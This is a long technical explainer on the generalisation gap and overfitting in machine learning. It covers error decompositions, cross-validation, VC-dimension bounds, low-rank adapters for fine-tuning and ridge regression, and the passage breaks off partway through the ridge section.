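# The generalisation gap and three ways to reduce overfitting: limiting capacity, regularising and averaging models

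## What the generalisation gap is and why learning depends on it

Machine learning builds predictive rules, called models, by fitting them to examples. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the function's outputs match a finite collection of cases with known answers. A spam filter is trained on emails that people have already sorted, a house-price model on past sales, and a language model on existing text. People then use these models on new cases, such as tomorrow's emails, houses now on the market, and sentences nobody has written yet. A model usually does worse on new cases than on the examples it was trained on, and the difference is its generalisation gap.

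Statisticians have three classical remedies for a large generalisation gap. They can limit what the model can represent. They can regularise, which means changing the training so that it favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Or they can train several models and average the predictions. Since the 2010s, however, practitioners have also used neural networks with far more parameters than training examples, which often fit their data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the standard theory of learning cannot explain this combination.

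### Two errors and the difference between them

Measuring error takes a loss, a number that scores one prediction against the right answer. For a yes/no label the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for a quantity such as a price it is usually the squared difference. The training error is the average loss over the n examples that trained the model. The true error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes it as what one would see on an infinite stream of further examples. Then

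generalisation gap = true error − training error.

Some authors take the absolute value of this difference, but the signed version has the advantage that the parts add up.

The definition assumes that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source. The source changes if spammers adopt a new style after a spam filter is trained, and independence fails if the same message appears in both the training data and the test data. Without this assumption, or another that links the new data to the old, a low error on the training examples implies nothing about the error on new ones.

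Nobody can compute the true error, because nobody has the full source. In practice, people keep some examples out of training and report the error on those, called the test error. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, object to the common habit of defining the gap as test error minus training error. The test error only estimates the true error, and treating the two as the same can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same data and changes in the source.

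### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Suppose someone has 1,000 labelled emails, 300 of them spam, and writes a program that stores each one with its label. When an incoming email matches a stored one exactly, the program returns the stored label. Otherwise it returns "not spam". Its training error is zero. Hardly any new emails match a stored one, so it lets nearly all the spam through and its true error is about 30%.

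If the 1,000 labels are shuffled at random, there is nothing left to learn, but a table built from them still has zero training error. The table's zero training error is therefore not evidence that the data contain a pattern. Neural networks can also behave this way. The University of Toronto's course notes *Lecture 5* (2020) describe a network with a separate internal unit for every possible input, which memorises any training set and has no basis for classifying anything else. If a model could not have fitted arbitrary labels but fits the real ones, it has probably learned a real pattern. Theorists have used this idea to derive bounds on the gap for models of limited capacity, where capacity is how flexibly a set of models can fit arbitrary data.

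Any learning method can fail to generalise, not only a lookup table. If each email is described by ten yes/no features, there are 1,024 possible emails. Training on 100 different ones leaves 924 unseen, and there are 2 to the power 924 ways of labelling them, all consistent with the training data. Exactly half of those labellings mark any given unseen email as spam. If all the labellings are equally likely, no learning method can beat a coin toss on the unseen emails.

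This is a small instance of a "no free lunch" theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) recounts the general result, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, that every learning method averages exactly 50% on unseen cases across all yes/no classification problems. The result needs the strong assumption that the labels have no structure, so seeing some of them gives no information about the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version without the averaging, in which every learning method has some task on which it probably does badly while another method does perfectly.

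Learning works because real problems are not drawn uniformly from all conceivable ones, but it also needs something other than the data to rule out most of the possible labellings, or to rank them. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes this as the need to exclude artificial cases. This prior preference is usually called inductive bias. It can come from the choice of which functions the model can express, from a penalty, or from the way the training procedure settles on one of many equally good fits. Even the lookup table had an inductive bias, which was to call everything unfamiliar harmless, but it was a poor one.

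### What a remedy can and cannot do

Rearranging the definition gives

true error = training error + generalisation gap.

Error on new data is training error plus the gap, so neither a small gap nor a small training error is enough to make a model good. Suppose someone fixes a rule before seeing any data, and the rule labels every email "not spam". It gets 30% of the training emails wrong and about 30% of new ones, so its gap is about zero. The lookup table gets no training emails wrong and 30% of new ones, so its gap is 30 points, but it is an equally bad filter.

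Every remedy for overfitting is meant to shrink the generalisation gap, but most can also raise the training error. A remedy helps when the gap falls by more than the training error rises. Once the training error is zero, as in many modern networks, the gap equals the true error, and Dive into Deep Learning points out that further progress can then come only from shrinking the gap.

The word "overfitting" has two meanings, and people often switch between them when arguing about remedies. Tang's lecture slides, *Machine Learning* (2026), give both. People usually say a model overfits when its test error is far above its training error. Under Tang's formal definition, a model overfits when some other model has a higher training error but a lower test error.

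A model with a larger generalisation gap can be the better model, and a model with a small gap can still overfit. Suppose model A has a training error of 2% and a true error of 10%, while model B has 9% and 12%. A's gap is eight points and B's is three, but A is better because its true error is lower. Now suppose model C has 20% and 22%. Its gap is only two points, but if a model D exists with 20.5% and 21%, C overfits in the formal sense, because its training error is half a point lower than D's and its true error is a full point higher. Overfitting in this sense always depends on a comparison with another model, and as Tang remarks, nobody knows of that model until someone finds it. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, warns that interpolation, or fitting the training data exactly, describes training error alone, whereas "overfitting" already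 implies that predictions suffer. The term is most useful in that stricter sense of fitting quirks of the training sample at the expense of a higher true error, which usually produces a large gap.

### Bias and variance

For squared error there is a second way to split up the true error, and it makes plainer what the remedies trade. Fix one input x. Its label y equals some true average value g plus noise with variance s. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source, training a model on each, and recording the prediction each one makes at x. Call the average of those predictions m. The miss of any single model is then a sum of three pieces:

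label − prediction = noise + (g − m) + (m − prediction).

Square both sides and average over training sets and noise. The cross terms vanish, because the noise in a new label has mean zero and is independent of the training data, and because the predictions scatter around m with mean zero by construction. What remains is

expected squared error = s + (g − m)² + variance of the prediction.

The difference g − m is the bias, the error that remains after averaging the fit over all possible training sets. The variance measures how much the fit changes from one training set to another. No model can remove s. A straight line fitted to curved data has a large bias and a small variance, while a wiggly curve through the same points has a small bias and a large variance. Bandeira and colleagues prove the identity for any fitting method, whether or not the model is linear.

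A more flexible model tends to have less bias and more variance. Textbooks often treat this "bias-variance tradeoff" as a rule that follows from the decomposition, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it, and it can fail even for very simple models. Curth tested it with nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the k training examples closest to the input, so a small k makes a flexible model. With 100 training examples and five input features, the textbook pattern appeared when she scored predictions at the training inputs. At new inputs, bias and variance both fell as k rose from 1 to about 10. A new input has no exact match in the training data, and its nearest example may be some way off, so averaging a few neighbours on different sides can land closer to the truth than copying one of them.

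### A worked example: least squares

The generalisation gap can be computed in full for least squares, which predicts a label as a weighted sum of p features and picks the weights that minimise the squared error on n examples. Suppose the labels are a weighted sum of those p features plus noise of variance s, no feature duplicates the others, and p is smaller than n.

Think of the n training labels as a single point in n-dimensional space. The sets of predictions that the model can produce form a flat p-dimensional slice of that space, and least squares picks the point in the slice nearest to the labels. The true values lie in the slice already, so only the noise matters. On average the noise contributes s in each of n perpendicular directions. The fit reproduces whatever noise falls in the p directions of the slice and leaves the rest as residual. So

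expected training error = s(n − p)/n = s(1 − p/n).

The p shares of noise that the fit reproduced are now errors in the predictions, amounting to sp/n per example. Draw fresh labels at the same inputs and each of them brings new noise of its own, so

expected error on fresh labels = s(1 + p/n).

The gap is 2sp/n. The absorbed noise counts twice because it lowers the training error and raises the prediction error. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) note in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that this value is exact, and that adding it to the training error gives Mallows's Cp, a classical criterion from 1973 for comparing models.

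The table below gives the values for n = 100 and s = 1. In the last column, the model is evaluated on new inputs as well as new labels, using another result from Rosset and Tibshirani.

| Features (p) | Training error | Fresh labels, same inputs | Gap, same inputs | New inputs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.02 |

The rows describe two problems, one with ten useful features and one with fifty. In the first, the two errors are close to 1, one just below it and the other just above. In the second, the training error is half the noise level, which no predictor could achieve on new labels.

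If the model leaves out a feature that matters, the resulting bias adds the same amount to the training error as to the error on fresh labels at the same inputs, so the gap stays at 2sp/n. A gap of this kind measures the noise the model absorbed and does not reflect anything the model was too simple to capture.

Fresh labels at old inputs are a convenient fiction, though, since the true error concerns new inputs too. When the inputs follow a normal distribution, Rosset and Tibshirani show, the gap on new inputs is

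(sp/n) × (2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)).

For ten features the correction is negligible. For fifty it raises the expected error from 1.50 to 2.02, because a new input may point in a direction that the training inputs barely covered, where the fitted weights are unreliable. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 features, the formula was very accurate for normal and evenly spread inputs, but too low for inputs with frequent extreme values. The distinction between training inputs and new inputs matters even more for models that fit noisy labels exactly. Curth shows that every such model has an expected error of 2s on fresh labels at the training inputs, however it behaves between them. On new inputs its error may be much lower or much higher.

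### The covariance behind the gap

The 2sp/n of least squares is a special case of a formula that covers any way of fitting a model under squared error. Take one training example with label y and prediction ŷ, and a fresh label y′ at the same input. Expand the two squared errors, (y′ − ŷ)² and (y − ŷ)², and subtract. The squares of the labels have the same average and cancel, and so do the squares of the predictions. Only the products differ. The fresh label is independent of the prediction, while the old label helped to produce it, so the difference is twice the covariance between y and ŷ. Averaging over the n examples gives

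gap = (2/n) × the sum, over all training examples, of Cov(label, its own prediction).

The covariance measures how much a prediction would move with its own label if the noise were redrawn and the model retrained. The statistician Bradley Efron named the difference "optimism" in 1986 because it measures how much the training error understates the prediction error (*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, 2021). Patil, Du and Tibshirani stress in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) that the result needs no assumption about the fitting procedure.

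A rule fixed in advance does not respond to the labels, so its covariances and its gap are zero. A lookup table copies each label, so each covariance is s and the gap is 2s, with zero training error and an average error of 2s on fresh labels. For least squares, the covariances sum to sp. Dividing the sum by s gives p for least squares and n for the lookup table, so statisticians interpret this ratio as an effective number of parameters, or degrees of freedom. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) uses it in that form. Under squared error and on the same inputs, any remedy that narrows the gap must reduce the sum of these covariances.

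### Measuring the gap and tuning the remedies

Outside such examples, s is unknown and few models have a usable formula for the gap, so practitioners measure it with held-out data. Because the trained model does not depend on these data, estimating its true error from them is no harder than estimating an average from a sample. If the true error rate is 10%, the error on a test set of 1,000 examples will typically be within about one percentage point of it, and the error on 10,000 examples within about a third of a point. The training examples do not give this kind of estimate, because the model was fitted to them.

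Practitioners also use held-out data to choose how strongly to apply a remedy, such as how many features or layers to allow, how heavy a penalty to impose, how many passes to make through the data, or how many models to average. Training error can't guide these choices. A penalty on large weights can only worsen the fit to the training data, so choosing by training error would always set the penalty to zero, and among nested models it would always pick the largest. Using the test set for these choices makes it unreliable as a test, because the winning settings are partly the ones that happened to suit its examples.

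The standard approach is to divide the data into three sets: a training set to fit the parameters, a validation set to choose the settings, and a test set to use once, at the end. The simplest way to choose the settings is a grid search, which trains a model for every combination of candidate values and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. Ten settings with three candidates each would need 59,049 training runs. The University of Toronto notes recommend trying random combinations instead, because often only two or three of the settings matter, and random draws try many different values of those. In practice, people follow the three-way division less strictly. A test set that guides many decisions gradually becomes a validation set, and Dive into Deep Learning acknowledges that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies.

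When data are scarce, holding out a separate portion leaves too few examples for training, and K-fold cross-validation makes better use of what there is. Bandeira and colleagues describe it for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The procedure shuffles the data and splits them into K equal folds, usually five or ten. For each candidate penalty, it fits the model K times, each time leaving out one fold and measuring the error on it. It then selects the penalty with the lowest average error. For each penalty, every example is used for testing exactly once, on a model that was not trained on it. The method goes back to papers by Stone in 1974 and Geisser in 1975.

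When K equals n, each fold is a single example. For least squares, this leave-one-out version needs no refitting. Rosset and Tibshirani instead divide each training residual by 1 − h, where h is the weight of the example's own label in its prediction. These weights average p/n. If every h equals that average, the expected leave-one-out error is s/(1 − p/n), which is 1.11 for the ten-feature problem above and 2.00 for the fifty-feature one. These values, calculated from only the 100 training examples, almost exactly match the errors on new inputs in the last column of the table.

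Cross-validation has two limits. Each fold's model trains on slightly less data than the final one, so the estimate tends to be a little pessimistic. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) also proved in *Cross-validation* that, for least squares, the method estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets of the same kind and does not track the error of the model actually fitted. That average is the right quantity for comparing methods, but it is less suitable for judging one particular model.

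The usual error bars for cross-validation are also too narrow, because the folds share training data and their errors are correlated. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, proved that, to a first approximation, no cross-validation scheme with the same training fraction has a lower variance than K-fold. K-fold gives every example equal weight in training and in testing, whereas schemes that draw a new random split each time give some examples more weight by chance. To the same approximation, K-fold's variance does not depend on the number of folds.

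K-fold cross-validation requires K training runs for every candidate setting. This is practical for a regression on a few thousand rows but infeasible for a language model that takes weeks to train. Developers of such models instead hold out a single set of text and measure the training objective on it. They use this validation loss to decide how large a penalty to use and when to stop training.

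## The case for limiting what a model can represent

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow from the late 1960s, studied how a learner benefits from giving up the lookup table's freedom to fit any labels. They showed that if the set of candidate models is small enough, in a sense they made precise, training error must be close to true error for all the candidates at once. A practitioner can then choose the model that fits the training data best and still trust its training error.

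### Why the guarantee has to cover every candidate

When a model is chosen for its low error on the training examples, that error tends to understate its error on new examples, and can do so by more when there are more candidate models to choose from.

Suppose 1,000 spam filters each label emails at random, with even odds, and are all tested on the same ten emails. Each filter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. The best filter will therefore probably have a training error of zero, even though its true error is 50%.

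Classical probability theory covers the frequency of a single event, but many applications require judging a whole class of events from one sample. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) therefore looked for conditions under which the largest difference between frequency and probability across the whole class shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This property, called uniform convergence, removes the problem of selection because a guarantee that covers every candidate also covers whichever one the training procedure chooses.

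### The bound for a finite set of models

Take a loss that lies between 0 and 1, and a single model fixed before anyone sees the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that the model's training error on n examples misses its true error by more than some tolerance t:

chance of a miss larger than t ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The factor of 2 covers misses in both directions. Now let there be M models. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

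chance that any of the M models misses by more than t ≤ 2M exp(−2nt²).

Set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability d and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − d, every model in the set satisfies

|true error − training error| ≤ √[(ln M + ln(2/d)) / 2n].

The derivation assumes independent examples from one source and nothing else about that source. It also holds for any way of choosing among the models. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses it to bound the true error of the model with the lowest training error. That model's true error is at most its training error plus t. Its training error is no higher than that of the model with the lowest true error, which is at most the lowest true error plus t. So the true error of the model with the lowest training error is at most 2t above the lowest true error in the set.

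The bound depends on the number of models, M, only through its logarithm, so it can be small even when M is very large. A family with one 32-bit parameter has at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, members, so ln M is at most 22.2. For d = 0.05, ln(2/d) is 3.7, and with 10,000 examples the gap is at most √(25.9/20,000), or about 0.036. If the training error is 5%, the true error is below 9% with probability at least 95%.

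With a thousand 32-bit parameters, ln M is about 22,200. The same 10,000 examples now give a bound of 1.05, which is useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. Ten million examples reduce the bound to 0.033. Keeping the bound at 0.036 requires about 8,600 more examples for each additional parameter.

For large networks, the bound requires an impractical number of examples. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, applies it to a 100-megabyte image network. Guaranteeing even a 50% chance that the best-fitting network comes within 20 percentage points of the best available one would take about 28 billion examples. Sutherland notes that the bound is loose because it adds up the chances of being misled by each model as though they were unrelated, even for two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight and make almost exactly the same errors.

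### Counting labellings instead of models

Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this waste, and the reliance on finite memory, by counting the ways the models can label the data. Consider all rules of the form "spam if the score is at most a". There are infinitely many values of a, but on r emails with different scores the rules can produce only r + 1 labellings, one for each place where the cut can fall. The growth function of a set of models is the largest number of labellings the set can produce on r points.

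Counting labellings of the training set is not quite enough, because the true error also depends on inputs outside it. Their proof replaces the true error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If some model's training error is far from its true error, it will probably be far from its error on the second sample too. Now only 2n points matter, and models that agree on all of them count as one. Both samples come from the same source, so which points land in the training half is a matter of chance, like dealing a shuffled pack into two hands. For any one labelling, a deal that puts far more of the errors in one hand than in the other is exponentially unlikely. The result is

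chance that any model misses by more than t ≤ 4 × growth(2n) × exp(−nt²/8),

provided that n is at least 2/t². For the threshold rules with 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, this gives a tolerance of 0.107. That is looser than the 0.036 from counting 32-bit numbers, but it holds for thresholds of unlimited precision.

They also proved that either the set can produce all 2^r labellings for every r, or, beyond some point, its growth function is bounded by a power of r. In the second case, the exponential factor eventually outweighs the growth function and the gap closes.

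Theorists use shattering to find where the growth slows. A set of models shatters a group of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest group that the set can shatter.

A straight line divides a plane into a positive and a negative side. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labelled in eight ways, and a line can produce each of them. If all three labels agree, the line can pass to one side of the triangle, and if one differs, the line can cut off that corner. So lines shatter these three points, but they cannot shatter any set of four. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line can put one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. If three or more lie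 in a row, no line can separate a middle point from its two neighbours. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. For linear boundaries with p features, it is p + 1.

For linear rules, then, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, counting the offset, but this is not true in general. The family of rules that label a number x positive when sin(2πwx) is above zero has one parameter, w, and an infinite VC dimension. Suppose the points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and w is written as a binary fraction. Multiplying w by 2 shifts its digits one place to the left, and the sine is positive when the first digit after the binary point is 0 and negative when it is 1. Each digit of w therefore sets the label of one point. Any list of labels can be written into w, with an extra digit 1 at the end to keep the sine from being zero, so the family shatters groups of every size.

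On a computer, a 32-bit w can store at most 32 such labels, and the finite bound of 0.036 applies to the sine rule as it does to any other one-parameter family. The number of parameters alone does not measure a model's capacity, either mathematically or in practice.

### The fundamental theorem and structural risk minimisation

For yes/no classification, a set of models has uniform convergence whatever the source of the data if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this the fundamental result of the theory. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, states that a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for the best-fitting model to approach the best model in the set, whatever the distribution. The "only if" half is related to the no-free-lunch theorem. If a set of models can shatter groups of examples of any size, there is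 always some problem on which the labels already seen give no information about the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that the equivalence does not hold for every kind of learning problem.

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives a version that is easy to calculate. With V for the VC dimension, and with probability at least 1 − d,

true error ≤ training error + √[(V(ln(2n/V) + 1) + ln(1/d)) / n].

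The square root is the confidence term. For a line in the plane and 10,000 examples, it is 0.057. Enlarging the set of models lowers the best achievable training error but raises the confidence term, so Vapnik proposed minimising their sum, a method called structural risk minimisation. The practitioner arranges the models in nested sets of increasing VC dimension, finds the best fit in each, and keeps the one with the lowest guaranteed error. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, 1991) describes this as tuning capacity to the amount of training data.

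The table shows an invented case with 10,000 examples, in which linear rules may use the first 10, 100 or 1,000 features. Dividing the allowed failure probability of 0.05 equally among the three sets of rules makes the guarantee cover all of them. For ten features, this raises the confidence term only slightly, from 9.8 to 9.9 points.

| Features | VC dimension | Training error | Confidence term | Guaranteed error |
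|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 20% | 9.9 points | 29.9% |
| 100 | 101 | 12% | 25.3 points | 37.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 8% | 63.3 points | 71.3% |

The method picks ten features, but the hundred-feature rule could easily have a true error of 14%. For the largest set, the bound guarantees only an error of at most 71.3%, which is worse than a coin toss. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for the worst possible source of data. Vapnik acknowledges that the worst case comes from rules with true errors near one half, while the interesting rules have small errors. He gives a sharper bound in which, at zero training error, the confidence term shrinks to the order of the square of the original term.

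Even the sharper form of the bound fails for large networks. *Deep Learning Generalization*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, points out that the bound far exceeds 1 when parameters outnumber examples, and that a network design has the same VC dimension whether it is fitting true labels or random ones. So practitioners keep the nested sets but drop the confidence term, and choose among the sets by validation error.

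In Vapnik's own test, networks learned to read handwritten and printed digits from US postal codes, with 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. A five-layer network trained only to fit the data had a test error of 5.1%. Adding a form of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, lowered the error to 4.1%, and smoothing the input images lowered it to 3.95%. People misread roughly 2.5%. The last two methods differ by three test images, but both improve on plain fitting by about twenty. Vapnik counts weight decay as structural risk minimisation too, since a cap on the overall size of the weights also defines nested sets.

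### Features, trees and shared weights

The simplest hard limit is to use fewer features. If the features are chosen using the data, the bound has to account for that choice as well. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from a thousand, which adds 54 to ln M, about as much as two and a half 32-bit parameters. Even so, ten weights, an offset and the choice of features together add far less to ln M than a thousand weights would.

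A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input and returns the label at the end of the branch it reaches, called a leaf. A tree of unlimited depth can give every distinct training example its own leaf, which makes it a lookup table. A tree of depth three has at most seven tests and eight leaves. If there are ten yes/no features, at most 10⁷ × 2⁸ such trees exist, or 2.56 billion. That is fewer than the number of values a single 32-bit parameter can take, so with 10,000 examples the gap is again at most 0.036. A doctor or a loan officer can also read a tree this small, notice a test that makes no sense, and explain a decision to the person it affects.

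The usual alternative to fixing a tree's depth is pruning, or growing a large tree and then cutting branches back. Cost-complexity pruning, the standard method, sets a fixed penalty per leaf and removes any branch that reduces the training error by less than the penalty for its extra leaves. Raising the penalty produces a nested series of smaller trees, from which one is chosen by cross-validation.

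Pruning a tree can find patterns that stopping its growth early would miss. Suppose an email is spam when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature alone misclassifies half the emails, so a procedure that stops when no split helps would never make the first one. A tree that splits on both features makes no errors.

Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, limit capacity by sharing weights. In a layer that turns an image of 28 by 28 pixels into another grid of the same size, connecting every output to every input takes 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. Connecting each output only to a 3 by 3 patch around its position reduces this to 7,056, and using the same nine weights at every position reduces it to nine. Vapnik's postal-code network used both restrictions. *Overfitting and Capacity Control* (Roweis, 2003) groups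 local patches with feature selection, as ways of setting chosen weights to zero. It treats sharing as a separate device that keeps a model's full structure while leaving few free numbers to estimate. Sharing assumes that an edge or a loop looks the same wherever it appears in an image, and it helps to the extent that this is true.

### Low-rank adapters

Developers of language models use a hard limit when they fine-tune, or train an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze each of the model's weight matrices W and add to it the product BA, scaled by a constant. They train only B and A, two much smaller matrices that together are called an adapter. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096.

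The full matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while the adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or one for every 128 in the full matrix. The adapted model is as large as before and keeps everything in W. The limit applies to the change added to W, which can act along only 16 independent directions out of 4,096.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measures how much such an adapter can memorise by training adapters on sequences of random tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Random sequences contain no pattern, so any success in predicting them must be memorisation. On a small model of 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter and a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40. Capacity also depended on where the adapter was placed. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those on the MLP layers, which process each position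 separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while those on the attention layers, which combine information across positions, stored 2.03.

Until recently, it was unclear whether this limit hurts performance in ordinary use. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA, at the usual low ranks, learned less than full finetuning in programming and mathematics. It compared the two methods in one setting with about 100,000 instruction examples and another with about 20 billion tokens of raw text.

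*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, worked out when the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappears. The experiments varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate, the size of each training step, in every condition. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate would put one at a disadvantage.

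On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at smaller ranks. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that, to match full fine-tuning, adapters must cover all the layers, especially the MLP layers, and their capacity must exceed the amount of information in the data.

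The second condition can be checked with rough arithmetic. Text typically carries about one bit per token for a trained model, and networks store about two bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 0.7 billion parameters, so it could memorise over a billion tokens, more than most fine-tuning sets contain. Reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward for each of its own attempts, needs far less capacity. One experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplied at most about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, can store more than that, and it matched full fine-tuning in this experiment.

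*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a larger scale, training nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial datasets. In 72 matched comparisons, LoRA never had a lower validation loss than full fine-tuning, but it recovered a median 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning while training between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters. Raising the rank helped up to about 64, and doubling it again changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats per token.

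LoRA never beat full fine-tuning in these runs, as it sometimes should have if restricting the change had reduced overfitting. It mainly saved resources. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as much arithmetic per pass as full fine-tuning, and one server can hold many adapters for a single base model. LoRA's results may also vary less in some settings. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), an adapter with 0.26% of the parameters of an image model scored about the same as full fine-tuning, and its standard deviation between random seeds was 0.011, against 0.019 for full fine-tuning.

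*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when their scores are similar.

### When the restriction is wrong

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the true error of the best-fitting model into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest true error of any model in the set. The estimation error is the chosen model's additional error, which arises because the sample is finite. More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error, and no theorem about the generalisation gap limits the approximation error.

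When emails are spam if exactly one of two features is present, the four combinations of features sit at the corners of a square with opposite corners alike, and no line can separate the two classes. The best linear rule gets three corners right and has a true error of 25%, however many emails it is trained on. A two-question tree solves the problem and is hardly a richer model. The linear rule fails because it has the wrong shape for this problem, and its low capacity does not make up for that.

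When a hard limit fails, the failure is at least visible in the training error. The linear rule's training error will also be near 25%, so anyone who looks at it will see that something is missing, whereas a lookup table's failure doesn't show in its perfect training score. Sterkenburg and colleagues count this as part of what the classical guarantee provides, since it can be used to detect a badly chosen set of models as well as to certify a good one.

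Adapters show both sides of the trade-off. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which the best change to the model has a specific rank. An adapter of lower rank has an error that no amount of data removes, while one of higher rank fits more noise, and its excess error grows in proportion to its rank. In fine-tuning runs on three small text-classification set-ups, the validation loss fell and then rose as the rank increased, and the rise was statistically significant in two.

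The language-model experiments fit this picture less neatly. O'Neill and colleagues saw the loss level off at high rank, with no clear rise, and Thinking Machines Lab found that an adapter short of capacity learned more slowly but did not hit a distinct loss floor. This is probably because real changes have no sharp cutoff in rank, so each added direction helps a little less than the one before.

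Some tasks need high capacity. *GRAFT* (2026) trains a language model to retrieve scientific papers by generating their identifiers, which requires it to memorise the collection. With a rank-256 adapter, the model placed 23.7% of the relevant papers in its top 20 results, only slightly more than with a rank-128 adapter. With full fine-tuning, it placed 32.2%.

Before training, nobody knows for certain which restriction suits a problem, and the theory provides no way to find out. Validation data can show that a limit is too tight, and loosening it is then easy if someone has thought of the model that was left out. Those who prefer penalties to limits would include that model from the start and penalise it.

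## The case for a flexible model with a penalty on complexity

A practitioner who does not know which restriction suits a problem can keep a flexible set of models and charge for complexity during training. The training procedure then minimises

misfit to the training data + λ × complexity,

where the practitioner chooses the strength λ (lambda), a number of zero or more. Every model in the set stays available, but a complicated one wins only if it fits the data better than a simple one by more than the difference in their charges.

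The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov published this method in the 1960s for equations whose solutions change greatly when the measurements change slightly. Arthur Hoerl, who worked at the chemical company DuPont, proposed it independently for regression in 1962 because least squares kept producing weights that were far too large or had the wrong sign. Hoerl and Kennard (1970) supplied the theory in *Ridge Regression*.

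### Ridge regression, one direction at a time

Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights.

Least squares can produce very large weights when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features are nearly equal in every training example and the label is their sum. Weights of 1 and 1 predict correctly, but weights of 101 and −99 do almost as well, and a little noise can make least squares choose weights like these. The sum of squared weights is 2 for the first pair and 20,002 for the second, so even with a small λ, the penalty on the second pair outweighs any slight improvement in fit.

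The exact effect of the penalty is easiest to see if we treat the training inputs as a cloud of points, with one dimension for each of the p features. The cloud is widest in one direction, then has a widest direction at right angles to that one, and so on through all p dimensions. If we use these directions as axes, the new features are uncorrelated, so the fit splits into p separate problems with one weight each. Rotating the axes does not change the sum of squared weights, so the penalty splits in the same way.

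Take a single axis. Let z be an example's position along it, and let d² be the sum of z² over the training examples, which measures how far the data spread in that direction. The weight w has to minimise

Σ(y − wz)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σzy/(d² + λ). Least squares, with λ at zero, gives Σzy/d². Therefore

ridge weight = least-squares weight × d²/(d² + λ).

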